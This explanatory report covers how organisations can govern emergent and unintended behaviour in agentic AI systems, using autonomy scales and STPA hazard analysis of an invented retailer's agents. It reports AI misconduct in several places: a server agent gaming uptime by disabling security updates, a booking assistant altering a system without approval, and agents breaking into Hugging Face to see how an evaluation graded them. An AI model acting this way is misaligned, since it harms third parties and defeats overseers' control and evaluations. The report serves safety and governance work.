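# Governing emergent and unintended behaviour in agentic AI systems

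## Agents, emergence and socio-technical systems

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the results. An agentic AI system consists of one or more agents and their tools, memory, permissions and monitoring. Organisations already use these systems to write software, answer customers' questions and extract information from documents, often without a person approving each step. Governing an agentic system means deciding what it may do, checking that it stays within those limits and taking responsibility for the outcome when it does not.

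Agents sometimes do things that nobody responsible for them wanted. An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still defeat their purpose, and several agents that each work correctly can together cause a service to fail. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate published with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies, therefore advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

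### The agentic loop and the parts of an agent

Most current agents rely on a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, such a model can describe how to restart a server but cannot restart one. The harness, the software around the model, turns the model's outputs into actions and returns the results to the model. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting loop as three repeating steps: plan, act and observe. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent.

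Suppose a company gives an agent the goal of keeping a server running. The harness assembles a prompt from the goal, the latest server readings and a list of available tools. The model returns a short plan and a request to use one tool, such as one that reads the error log. The harness runs that command and adds the output to the next prompt. The log shows a full disk, so the model requests a clean-up, and the harness carries it out and reports the free space. The loop continues until the model reports that the server is healthy or the harness reaches its step limit. Saying that the agent "plans" means only that it produces the kind of output a person would produce when planning. Reid and colleagues make the same reservation about their own vocabulary.

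Usage of "harness" varies a little. Reid and colleagues use it for the code that runs the loop and call the added tools and memory modules a "scaffold". *Agentic Large Language Models*, the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses "harness" for all of these, so an agent is a model plus a harness. This usage is more convenient. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, lists the parts in more detail. The table below applies its main items, with the harness added, to the server agent.

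| Part | What it does | In the server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets the situation and proposes the next step | A language model from an outside developer |
| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language | "Keep downtime to a minimum" |
| Memory | Holds information from earlier steps or sessions | Notes on last month's crashes |
| Tools | Let the agent read or change other systems | Commands that restart services and edit settings |
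| Harness | Runs the loop and connects the other parts | The program that executes each command |
| Controls | Restrict access, block unsafe steps or require human approval | A person must approve any deletion |
| Logs | Record actions and decisions | Every command, with its time and output |

IMDA added controls and logging to its list of core parts only in the May 2026 version. The change is sensible, because the same model with the same tools poses different risks when nobody can see what it did. The framework also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it decides how to act without human approval. A research agent that can read anything but change nothing may have high autonomy and a small action-space, while an agent that can move money may have little autonomy because it has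 to follow a fixed procedure.

### Several agents together

A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect each other's knowledge or actions. The link between two agents may be a direct message, a call from one program to another, or just a file that both can edit. IMDA describes three common layouts.

In a sequential layout, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. For example, one agent reads an invoice, another matches it to an order, and a third drafts the payment. If the first agent misreads a figure, the error passes to the later agents. In a supervisor layout, one agent coordinates several specialists and calls on each as it would call a tool. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed, which suits open-ended enquiry better than routine processing. It also makes it harder to reconstruct what happened, since a task can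 take a different path on each run. All three layouts let the designer give each agent a narrow set of permissions, whereas a single agent doing the whole job would need all of them.

In their consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding tools were an exception, since they start worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel. But agents that serve different employees may also interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Two scheduling assistants that edit the same calendar form a multi-agent system even if nobody intended to build one, and a list of the systems that an organisation designed as multi-agent would omit them.

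### What "emergent" means

The idea that a whole can behave unlike its parts is much older than AI. In its best-known modern statement, *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it. Anderson was cautious about extending the lesson to biology and culture. He thought that perhaps only one general point carried over, which was that building up from parts to whole is nearly impossible, while working back from whole to parts can be very fruitful. This is mildly encouraging for people who govern agents, because an investigator may be able to explain a failure that no reviewer could have predicted from the components.

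In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) offered a test, which Anderson had not, for telling emergent behaviour from the merely complicated. Consider a system *S* with many small parts, a rule *D* that governs how the parts change from moment to moment, and a large-scale feature *P* of the whole. Bedau calls *P* weakly emergent if one can derive it from *D* and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by running the rule step by step.

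Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off smaller patterns. The rule and the starting pattern determine whether it will grow for ever, but the only known way to find out is to run the game, which shows that the growth stops after 1,103 steps.

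Bedau contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that do not work through its parts, an idea he finds "uncomfortably like magic". *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection, from Wilson among others, that defining emergence by what cannot be derived describes only the limits of our knowledge. Bedau answers that even an ideal calculator, however fast, would have to go through the steps. The dispute matters less in practice than in philosophy because, on either view, the reliable way to learn what the whole system will do is to run it. Experimenters therefore study groups of agents as well as single ones.

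Mogul (2006) brought the idea to computing in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, defining emergent behaviour as behaviour that is hard to predict from a system's components. Mogul expected unwanted emergent behaviour to become more common as software grew more complex and interconnected. In a retry storm, a familiar example, a server slows down briefly and its clients, each acting reasonably, stop waiting and resend their requests. The repeated requests slow the server further, which causes more retries, and the overload can continue long after the original cause has gone.

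In *Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides on emergence in general that lists Mogul's paper among its examples, the computer scientist John Rushby asked whether failures that nobody could predict from a system's components or design are emergent or just unexpected. He thought they were probably just unexpected, but allowed that it might still be useful to treat them as a separate kind. His doubt is fair if emergence is defined by prediction, because what is predictable depends on who is predicting. It is better to define emergent behaviour by where it occurs, as behaviour of a whole system that arises from interaction and is not found in any part examined alone. A retry storm fits this definition, even though experienced engineers now expect it.

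AI researchers also use "emergent" in two other ways, and neither fits this definition. One use refers to abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, as in Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring often makes steady improvement look sudden. For example, if a test gives credit only when all ten digits of an answer are right, and errors are independent, then raising accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% to 95% raises the share of fully correct answers from 0.1% to 11% to 60%.

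The other use is "emergent misalignment". In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Both phenomena occur within a single model, so a tester can find them by examining that model alone. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance puts unforeseen model capabilities and instability among interacting agents under one heading, which makes it harder to see that they need different tests.

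### Unintended consequences and specification gaming

Whether anyone wanted a behaviour is a separate matter. In his classic paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not foresee. He gave five causes. People may be ignorant of relevant facts. They may make errors, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so urgently that they fail to consider later ones, or hold basic values that require an action whatever its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the conduct it describes. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would become ever more concentrated, which helped to spur the organisation of labour that counteracted this trend.

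Merton's title uses the word "unanticipated", and he did not assume that unforeseen results are bad. Most later writers say "unintended", which has a slightly different meaning, since a manager can foresee a side effect without wanting it. For AI systems, the useful notion is unintended behaviour, which is behaviour that the people responsible did not want or sanction, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

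Emergent and unintended are therefore different properties, and a behaviour can have either, both or neither.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in one part alone** | The server agent restarts a crashed service, as its instructions direct | The server agent turns off security updates to avoid reboots |
| **Arises from interaction** | Agents that take jobs from a shared list spread the work evenly, though none has an instruction to do so | Agents keep replanning and handing an unclear task to each other until the system runs short of resources |

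The example at the bottom right comes from a hypothetical scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance. In it, the strain causes partial failures, some agents then produce false outputs, and others accept these as true. A small coordination flaw starts the cascade, which a reviewer who checked each agent separately would not see.

The classification also depends on what counts as a part. If the part is the whole server agent, with its goal and permissions, a tester can find the disabled updates by examining that agent alone. Testing only the bare model would not reveal them, because a model without tools cannot disable anything. It therefore helps to specify the parts before calling a behaviour emergent.

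The disabled updates are the Directorate's own example of specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal or measure in a way that defeats its purpose. (Researchers call this reward hacking when it earns reward during training.) If updates force one ten-minute reboot a month, the best possible uptime over thirty days is about 99.98% with updates on and 100% with them off. An agent that is measured only on uptime and has permission to change the update settings will therefore score higher by turning updates off. Doing so requires no intent to cheat, and it is not a mistake by the measure the agent was given. The company wanted the server to be both available and secure, but specified only availability.

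In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant in Australia, asked to book gym classes, had altered a booking system without approval to reserve places further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the incident the next day to illustrate the risk of specification gaming. The user's goal was only part of the problem. The booking system also let the assistant make changes that no customer should have been able to make, and the person who lost a place had no dealings with the assistant.

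### What "socio-technical" adds

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technology that together produce an outcome. The concept comes from research in British coal mines. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute reported in 1951 that a mechanised method of cutting coal had broken up the small crews who used to do the whole job, and that absence and poor output had followed. In later Tavistock studies of crews using the same machinery, those who shared the tasks produced more and missed fewer shifts than those who divided the work differently.

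In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulation and social norms jointly produce agents' behaviour and impact. Their argument is conceptual and draws on existing literature. They do not follow one agent through two workplaces and measure the difference, as the Tavistock researchers did with coal crews, but it is easy to see how the difference would arise.

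Two companies might install the same server agent and both require a person to approve any change to security settings. At the first, the reviewer sees ten requests a day, and staff review missing updates every week. At the second, the reviewer sees four hundred requests a day and earns a bonus for uptime, and nobody is assigned to check updates. The agent may propose turning updates off at both companies. The first will probably refuse, or notice within the week. The second may approve the change in a few seconds, and if the agent keeps a memory of past approvals, it may propose the same change more readily next time, so its behaviour would also begin to differ between the companies. An audit of the model and its code on the day of installation would find no difference between the two.

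Hurried reviewers are also susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, which IMDA regards as a growing concern as agents become more capable. Its suggested safeguards include monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, which are measures of the workplace rather than the model.

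## Deciding whether a system needs governance made for agents

Most organisations that adopt agents already have procedures for approving software, vetting suppliers and supervising staff. They need to find out which of these will still work for a particular system. That depends on what the system can do, so two systems built on the same model can need quite different treatment.

For some years, an invented online retailer has used a model that reads customers' complaints and recommends whether to pay a refund, with an employee making the decision. The retailer now replaces the model with three agents. The first answers customers and can pay refunds of up to $200 each without approval, while larger claims go to an employee. It handles 2,000 requests a day, worth $40 on average, so it decides on about $80,000 of claims a day. If it paid the maximum on every request, the daily cost would be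 $400,000. The second agent checks claims for fraud and can hold a payment until an employee has reviewed it. The third reorders stock, and the retailer's buyers see only a weekly summary of its orders.

### What agents have that earlier tools lacked

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treat agency as a matter of degree and identify four traits that make a system more agentic. For example, a person compiling a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write up the notes, while a more agentic system can do these steps itself when given only the topic.

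Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. A conventional refund program follows rules that an auditor can read, such as paying any claim made within thirty days of delivery. A refund agent whose goal is to resolve complaints fairly works out its steps only after a customer writes in. Whoever governs the agent therefore has no complete procedure to review beforehand and has to judge it by its conduct.

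Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts a chatbot, which can write malicious code that somebody else has to run, with an agent that can break into a website itself. Similarly, the retailer loses money on the refund agent's first bad refund, whereas an employee who noticed a bad recommendation from the older model could reject it before any money was paid.

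Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it were built to achieve a particular measurable objective. It makes specification gaming possible. If the retailer scores the refund agent on the share of complaints it closes within five minutes, paying doubtful claims will raise the score, so the governor has to examine the measure as well as the agent.

Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicting far ahead. It makes checking one step at a time less effective, because each of the stock agent's orders may look reasonable on its own even when the series is based on a mistake. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps then order far too much or too little.

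The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies list nearly the same traits, but replace direct impact with autonomous action. Chan and colleagues deliberately separated autonomy from agency. Many factory robots are autonomous without being agents in this sense, because they run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. The distinction is useful when deciding how to govern a system. A program that refunds every cancelled order overnight by a fixed rule acts directly and unattended, but ordinary software governance suits it because anyone can read the rule.

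Some critics object that calling software an "agent" lets the people behind it escape blame. Chan and colleagues agree that responsibility stays with people, and point out that employers can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They use the word because they think developers do not fully control these systems, and that pretending otherwise makes harms harder to anticipate.

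### Grading the differences

A governor can look for the four traits, and several classification schemes are meant to grade them. IMDA's two axes, action-space and autonomy, correspond roughly to the severity and likelihood of a failure. In IMDA's list of risk factors, severity depends on which systems an agent can change and how reversible its actions are, and likelihood depends on how freely the agent can choose its own steps.

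IMDA also describes four levels of human involvement. At the first and most restrictive level, a person approves every action. At the second, the person and the agent work together. The agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps or after a failure. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

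*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues for treating an action's reversibility separately from who authorised it, because human approval does not make an action easier to reverse. A mistaken refund is as hard to recover from a customer when an employee approved it as when the agent paid it alone.

IMDA's levels draw on work by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

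1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work.
3. A consultant gives feedback and direction but may have no way to take over.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent.
5. An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but do nothing else.

Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. So a supplier's offer of a more capable model is not in itself a reason for the retailer to remove an approval step.

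Their definition of a user causes a problem here, however, because it covers whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system. The refund agent's user is then the customer, who wants the money and so is a poor check on whether it should be paid. If the refund agent queries the fraud agent, the fraud agent's user is a piece of software. The retailer should apply the levels to the employee responsible for each agent. Otherwise an agent could count as closely supervised even though no employee ever looks at it.

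Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help companies sort their own agents by risk, traces the idea back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea machines. The same number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng and colleagues' scale instead describes the user's role, which is collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3. A contract for "level 3 autonomy" is therefore unclear unless it names the scale.

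In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy scale from one used for driverless cars. Efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings. Goal complexity runs from a single goal the agent can pursue directly to goals it has to break into parts and balance against each other. Generality is the range of tasks the agent can do.

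The efficacy score comes from a grid that combines how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with limited effects scores 1 in a simulation, 2 where people must carry out what it proposes, and 3 in the physical world. In the resulting four-score profiles, Waymo's driverless car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but only 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for generality and 2 for autonomy and efficacy. The car is the narrower system but needs much stricter oversight, which would not be obvious from a single score for how advanced the AI is.

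Payment software fits this grid badly. The refund agent moves real money with no person in between but touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had similar difficulty placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate software tools directly, and gave it an efficacy of 3. The refund agent belongs at about the same level, and the older model at 2. One level seems too small a difference for a change that takes decisions about $80,000 a day away from employees, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as a rough guide that needs refining.

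The table below classifies the older model and the three agents. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| | Older model | Refund agent | Fraud agent | Stock agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agentic traits** | Some goal-directedness | Underspecified goal, direct impact, goal-directedness | Goal-directedness; direct impact when it holds a payment | All four, especially planning |
| **Action-space** | Reads complaints | Reads orders, writes to customers, pays up to $200 | Reads claims, holds payments | Reads sales, places orders |
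| **Human involvement (IMDA)** | Approves every action | Approves critical steps | Approves critical steps | Observes |
| **Employee's role (five levels)** | 1, operator | 4, approver | 4, approver | 5, observer |
| **Autonomy** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Efficacy** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Goal complexity** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **Generality** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All the schemes separate the older model from the refund agent, even if the retailer uses the same language model in both. They are less helpful for assessing the three agents as a group, because each row covers only one agent. IMDA describes a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The retailer's refund and fraud agents could easily conflict in the same way, and their separate grades would not show this risk.

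### Where older governance stops working

Conventional approval assumes that a product will stay much the same after an organisation has assessed it, so the organisation reviews it again when the supplier announces a material change. An article in Solicitors Journal argues that this approach fails for agents because they assemble much of what guides them while running, from documents, memory and the results of earlier actions. Companies have procedures for new software releases, but an agent's behaviour can change without one. If the refund agent keeps notes on which replies satisfied angry customers, it may gradually become more generous while its model, instructions and entry in the company's register stay the same.

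Permissions can become outdated in a similar way. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's hypothetical scenarios, a company adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer-support tickets, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the old permissions to manage customer accounts, and then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Feng and colleagues propose a certificate, issued by an outside body, that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. It would lapse whenever the agent's tools or environment changed. The principle is sound, but a company that changes its tools every week would need either a certifier that works very quickly or a narrow definition of what counts as a change.

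A recommendation does nothing until someone reads it, and much existing governance relies on that pause. The retailer could restore it by requiring an employee to approve every refund. At two minutes each, reviewing 2,000 requests a day would take about 67 hours, which is more than eight full-time employees could cover, so the agent would save little labour. Fewer reviewers would have less time for each request. According to the *Solicitors Journal* article, real oversight requires a reviewer to understand the proposed action and to have the relevant evidence, the authority to intervene and enough time. Where intervention is impossible in practice, the article calls the human in the loop "mostly blame allocation to the last person shown the screen".

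Procedures for escalating problems also assume that trouble develops at a human pace. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a group of agents before anyone can intervene. Speed is a much bigger problem when one agent's output triggers another. The stock agent could act on a false returns figure within seconds, and the goods might be on a lorry by the afternoon. Speed matters less for the refund agent, which can work no faster than customers write in and handles the same volume as the old staff of clerks did. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, a fault that a manager discovers after six hours will have affected at most 500 requests, worth about $20,000.

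The assumption that errors are independent is probably the most harmful one to get wrong. Clerks who decide on refunds make mistakes for different reasons, so they seldom all make the same one at the same time. Reid and colleagues point out that copies of one agent share its flaws, so a single fault can appear in all of them at once. Suppose that 1% of refund decisions are wrong. If the errors are independent, the retailer can expect about 20 a day and will almost never see more than 40. If they all have one cause, which affects every decision on one day in a hundred and none on the other days, the average is still 20 a day, but the errors arrive 2,000 at a time and put $80,000 at stake. A week's trial would then have a 93% chance of finding no errors.

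Correlated errors also make a second check less effective. Suppose the refund agent wrongly accepts 2% of claims, or 40 a day, and the fraud agent misses a tenth of those. Four bad refunds a day would get through. If both agents use the same model and the same kinds of claim mislead them, the number could approach 40, even though the company's diagram would still show two separate checks.

Finally, organisations rely on people's fear of consequences. A clerk who pays refunds to friends may lose the job or face prosecution, and the other clerks know it. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter agents, whose identities may last only as long as a task. Deleting one agent does not restrain the next. Agents also weaken separation of duties. When one employee requests a payment and another approves it, a fraud needs two people willing to take the risk. According to the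 *Solicitors Journal* article, a single agent may in practice be able to propose, approve and carry out the same transaction, even if someone properly authorised each permission. Deterrence still works on the people who deploy the agent, which is one reason the law's treatment of them matters.

### The case against new governance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends that organisations deal with agents inside their existing cyber security frameworks. It argues that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems that face many of the same threats, and that established principles, such as giving each account the fewest permissions it needs, apply to them too. Its scenarios support this. In one kind of attack, the attacker uses a trusted program to do what they could not do directly, a weakness that security specialists named the "confused deputy" long before language models. A separate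 AI committee that ignored this experience would repeat mistakes that security specialists have already seen.

Security frameworks are weaker where there is no attacker. They mainly check whether an account has permission to do something, and the refund agent has permission to pay $40. Paying $40 to a customer who does not deserve it breaks no access rule. The agencies seem to recognise the limits of their position, since they also warn that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents.

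IMDA describes the underlying risks as familiar ones that agents inherit from ordinary software and from language models. Models already invented facts, leaked data and followed instructions that attackers had hidden in documents. Agents change how these faults take effect. For example, an invented order number can lead to a payment to the wrong account. IMDA is right that the harms are familiar, since retailers have always lost money to mistaken refunds, but a familiar harm can need a new safeguard if the old one depended on a clerk noticing the mistake. IMDA considers it an open question how far groups of agents bring risks of a different kind.

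Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and believe that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They think developers and deployers should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation filling the gaps. They are sceptical of requiring a person to approve every action, because they think either the person will approve actions without properly checking them or the company will lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, tight permissions and actions that people can reverse.

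People who want governance made for agents recommend most of the same things, and the disagreement is largely about what governments should do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses the normal processes of government. A retailer that restricts its own refund agent may be acting before any harm has happened, but it is restricting only itself. Someone at the retailer could accept their whole argument about government intervention and still rewrite the retailer's approval procedure.

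Their confidence that control will remain manageable is more open to dispute. They expect that AI systems will not become much more capable than people who work with AI, and a string of incidents in 2026 has made that harder to defend. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) looks for a middle ground between cyber security specialists and AI safety researchers. Many of the safety researchers regard such incidents as a crisis of alignment, meaning that the systems do not pursue the aims their developers intended. Both camps have a point. Stricter isolation might have stopped the agents whatever they were pursuing, but a security team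 watching only for intruders would not have been watching the agents, which were already inside.

Critics of older governance also concede points in its favour. The *Solicitors Journal* article argues that most companies' AI programmes govern the wrong thing, but accepts that traditional governance remains necessary. Some of its evidence comes from laboratory simulations, which it acknowledges do not show how agents routinely behave. Reid and colleagues think organisations can extend to agents much of what they already do with people, including narrow permissions, separate duties, audit trails and supplier checks. They reserve new methods for cases where replacing a person with an agent breaks an assumption behind the existing ones.

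That is the most practical position, and it lets the retailer decide case by case. The older model can stay under ordinary software governance because an employee reads each recommendation before anything happens, though someone should check that the employee still sometimes disagrees with it. The refund agent does not fit most of the old assumptions and needs its own procedures. The retailer should assess the three agents both individually and together as one system. It also may not want an agent for every refund. IMDA notes that fixed workflows serve some tasks better, and a refund for an order that the warehouse never shipped is a good candidate because a two-line rule can settle it.

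## Finding hazards before deployment

Assessing the retailer's three agents as one system means looking for failures that nobody has yet seen. One such failure could begin when the fraud agent replies too slowly. The refund agent's instructions are to send each claim to the fraud agent, and to pay if the claim looks valid and the fraud agent has not placed a hold. The harness waits ten seconds for an answer. When a claim comes with long documents, the check may take twelve seconds, so the refund agent finds no hold and pays. Some customers who falsely report a missing parcel then get their money and keep the goods. The stock agent's instructions are to estimate demand as sales minus refunds, so it calculates that demand is falling and orders less. All three agents have followed their instructions, but the retailer loses money and runs out of stock.

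Reid and colleagues distinguish risk factors from failure modes, which helps in analysing such a chain. A risk factor is a condition of the deployment that makes failure more likely without being a failure itself. One example is the loose way the retailer's agents exchange results, since silence can mean either "no fraud found" or "no answer yet". A failure mode is a specific way the system can fail, such as paying unchecked claims. One risk factor can contribute to several failure modes, but a deployment with a risk factor can still succeed.

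The remaining terms describe what the retailer can do about the failure. A prevention control makes it less likely, for example by requiring an explicit "cleared" before any payment. A recovery control detects a failure under way and limits the harm, for example with an alarm that stops payments when timeouts become frequent. Assurance means checking that these controls work, perhaps by deliberately delaying the fraud agent. Foundational controls provide what the others depend on, such as a shared log in which staff can match each payment with its fraud check.

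Missing information causes a similar problem in one of Reid and colleagues' examples. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, the empty fields would stop the booking until the chatbot had asked the contractor for the missing details.

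### Why checking each agent separately is not enough

The retailer could test each agent and find little wrong. Suppose the fraud agent answers in time on 99% of the 2,000 daily claims, so twenty time out, and 5% of all claims are false. If slow checks and false claims are unrelated, about one of the twenty will be false, at a cost of about $40. But long forged documents may be what slows the checks, in which case all twenty could be false and the cost would be $800.

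The effect on stock could be worse. Suppose all twenty claims concern a popular kettle that sells 100 a day. Normally ten customers a day return their kettles for a refund and the kettles are resold, so the stock agent orders 90 and stock stays level. The false claims raise refunds to 30, so the agent orders 70. Only ten kettles come back, so stock falls by 20 a day and a reserve of 140 lasts a week. The buyers' weekly summary would show a modest fall in orders, which looks like a sensible response to weaker demand. Once the reserve runs out, sales fall for lack of kettles, and the agent's formula treats this as a further fall in demand. If deliveries take a day and refunds continue at the same rate, the retailer sells only 20 kettles on the fourth day of the shortage, although customers still want 100.

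Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* why the usual approach misses such failures. Engineers have traditionally divided a system into components, analysed each one and combined the results. This works if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as together, form no feedback loops and interact in ways that can be studied two at a time. The kettle example breaks all four conditions. Even a careful test of the refund and fraud agents together would show only a few unchecked payments a day, because the shelves don't empty until the stock agent joins them.

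Real accidents have followed the same pattern. The Mars Polar Lander's software was designed to shut down the engines when sensors on the legs signalled a landing. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, so the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the device, so the cars could not be driven off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas point out that no component had failed in either case.

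In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow used the title phrase for such events. He meant that the way some systems are built makes these accidents possible, even if they happen rarely. He blamed interactions too complex for operators to foresee, together with tight coupling, in which trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that agentic systems are often tightly coupled, so trouble can spread through them in the same way.

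A "normal" accident can still be foreseeable. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, accept that accidents can happen when everything works as intended, but they reject the idea that disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl came from unforeseeable interactions. They argue that people usually knew about the hazards and their organisations did not act. Before the Challenger disaster, for example, some engineers knew that the space shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold. At the retailer, one employee probably knows about the ten-second limit and another knows how the stock agent calculates demand. A good analysis would bring the two facts together.

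### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Researchers at MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method that treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst asks how each decision-maker, whether a person or a program, could give a command that endangers the whole system, rather than which part might break. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA for agentic systems, along with its security extension, STPA-Sec, and CAST, a companion method for investigating incidents.

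The analyst begins by identifying losses and hazards. A loss is any harm that stakeholders find unacceptable. The retailer wants to avoid paying false claims, losing sales to empty shelves and driving away honest customers. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The retailer's hazards include "a refund goes out before its fraud check is complete", "stock orders do not match what customers want" and "valid claims wait too long". A wave of false claims is an outside condition rather than a hazard, because the retailer cannot control how many people attempt fraud. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "no refund goes out before its fraud check is complete". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because an analyst who starts with "the fraud agent is slow" may overlook other possible causes of the same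 hazard.

The next step is to model the control structure, which shows what each controller can command and what information it gets back. Each controller has a process model, the picture of the world it uses to make decisions.

| Controller | Commands | Information received | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Pays a claim | The claim, the order and any hold | No hold means the claim is clear |
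| Fraud agent | Holds a payment | The claim and its documents | The payment waits for the check |
| Stock agent | Orders goods | Sales and refunds | A refund means one less item wanted |
| Buyers | Change the stock agent's limits | A weekly summary of orders | Orders follow demand |

Drawing up the structure can be enough to reveal a flaw. Here the refund and fraud agents act on the same payment with different assumptions about who waits for whom, and nobody receives a report of timeouts. The model allows for commands not being obeyed, which suits AI agents because they do not always follow their instructions.

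In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The analyst checks every command for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action.

| | Pay a refund | Hold a payment | Order stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not given when needed** | A valid claim stays unpaid | A false claim goes through | Shelves empty while demand is steady |
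| **Given in the wrong context or amount** | The agent pays while the fraud check is unfinished | The agent holds a plainly valid claim | The agent orders too little while demand is steady |
| **Too early, too late or out of order** | The refund arrives weeks after approval | The hold arrives after the payment | The order misses the supplier's deadline |
| **Stopped too soon or continued too long** | Does not apply to a single payment | The hold ends before an employee reviews the claim | A standing order continues after demand has gone |

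The timeout appears twice, as a payment made too soon and as a hold that arrives too late, so an analyst who misses the problem from one agent's side may find it from the other's. Each entry describes the actual situation, and the last step examines why the agent misjudged it.

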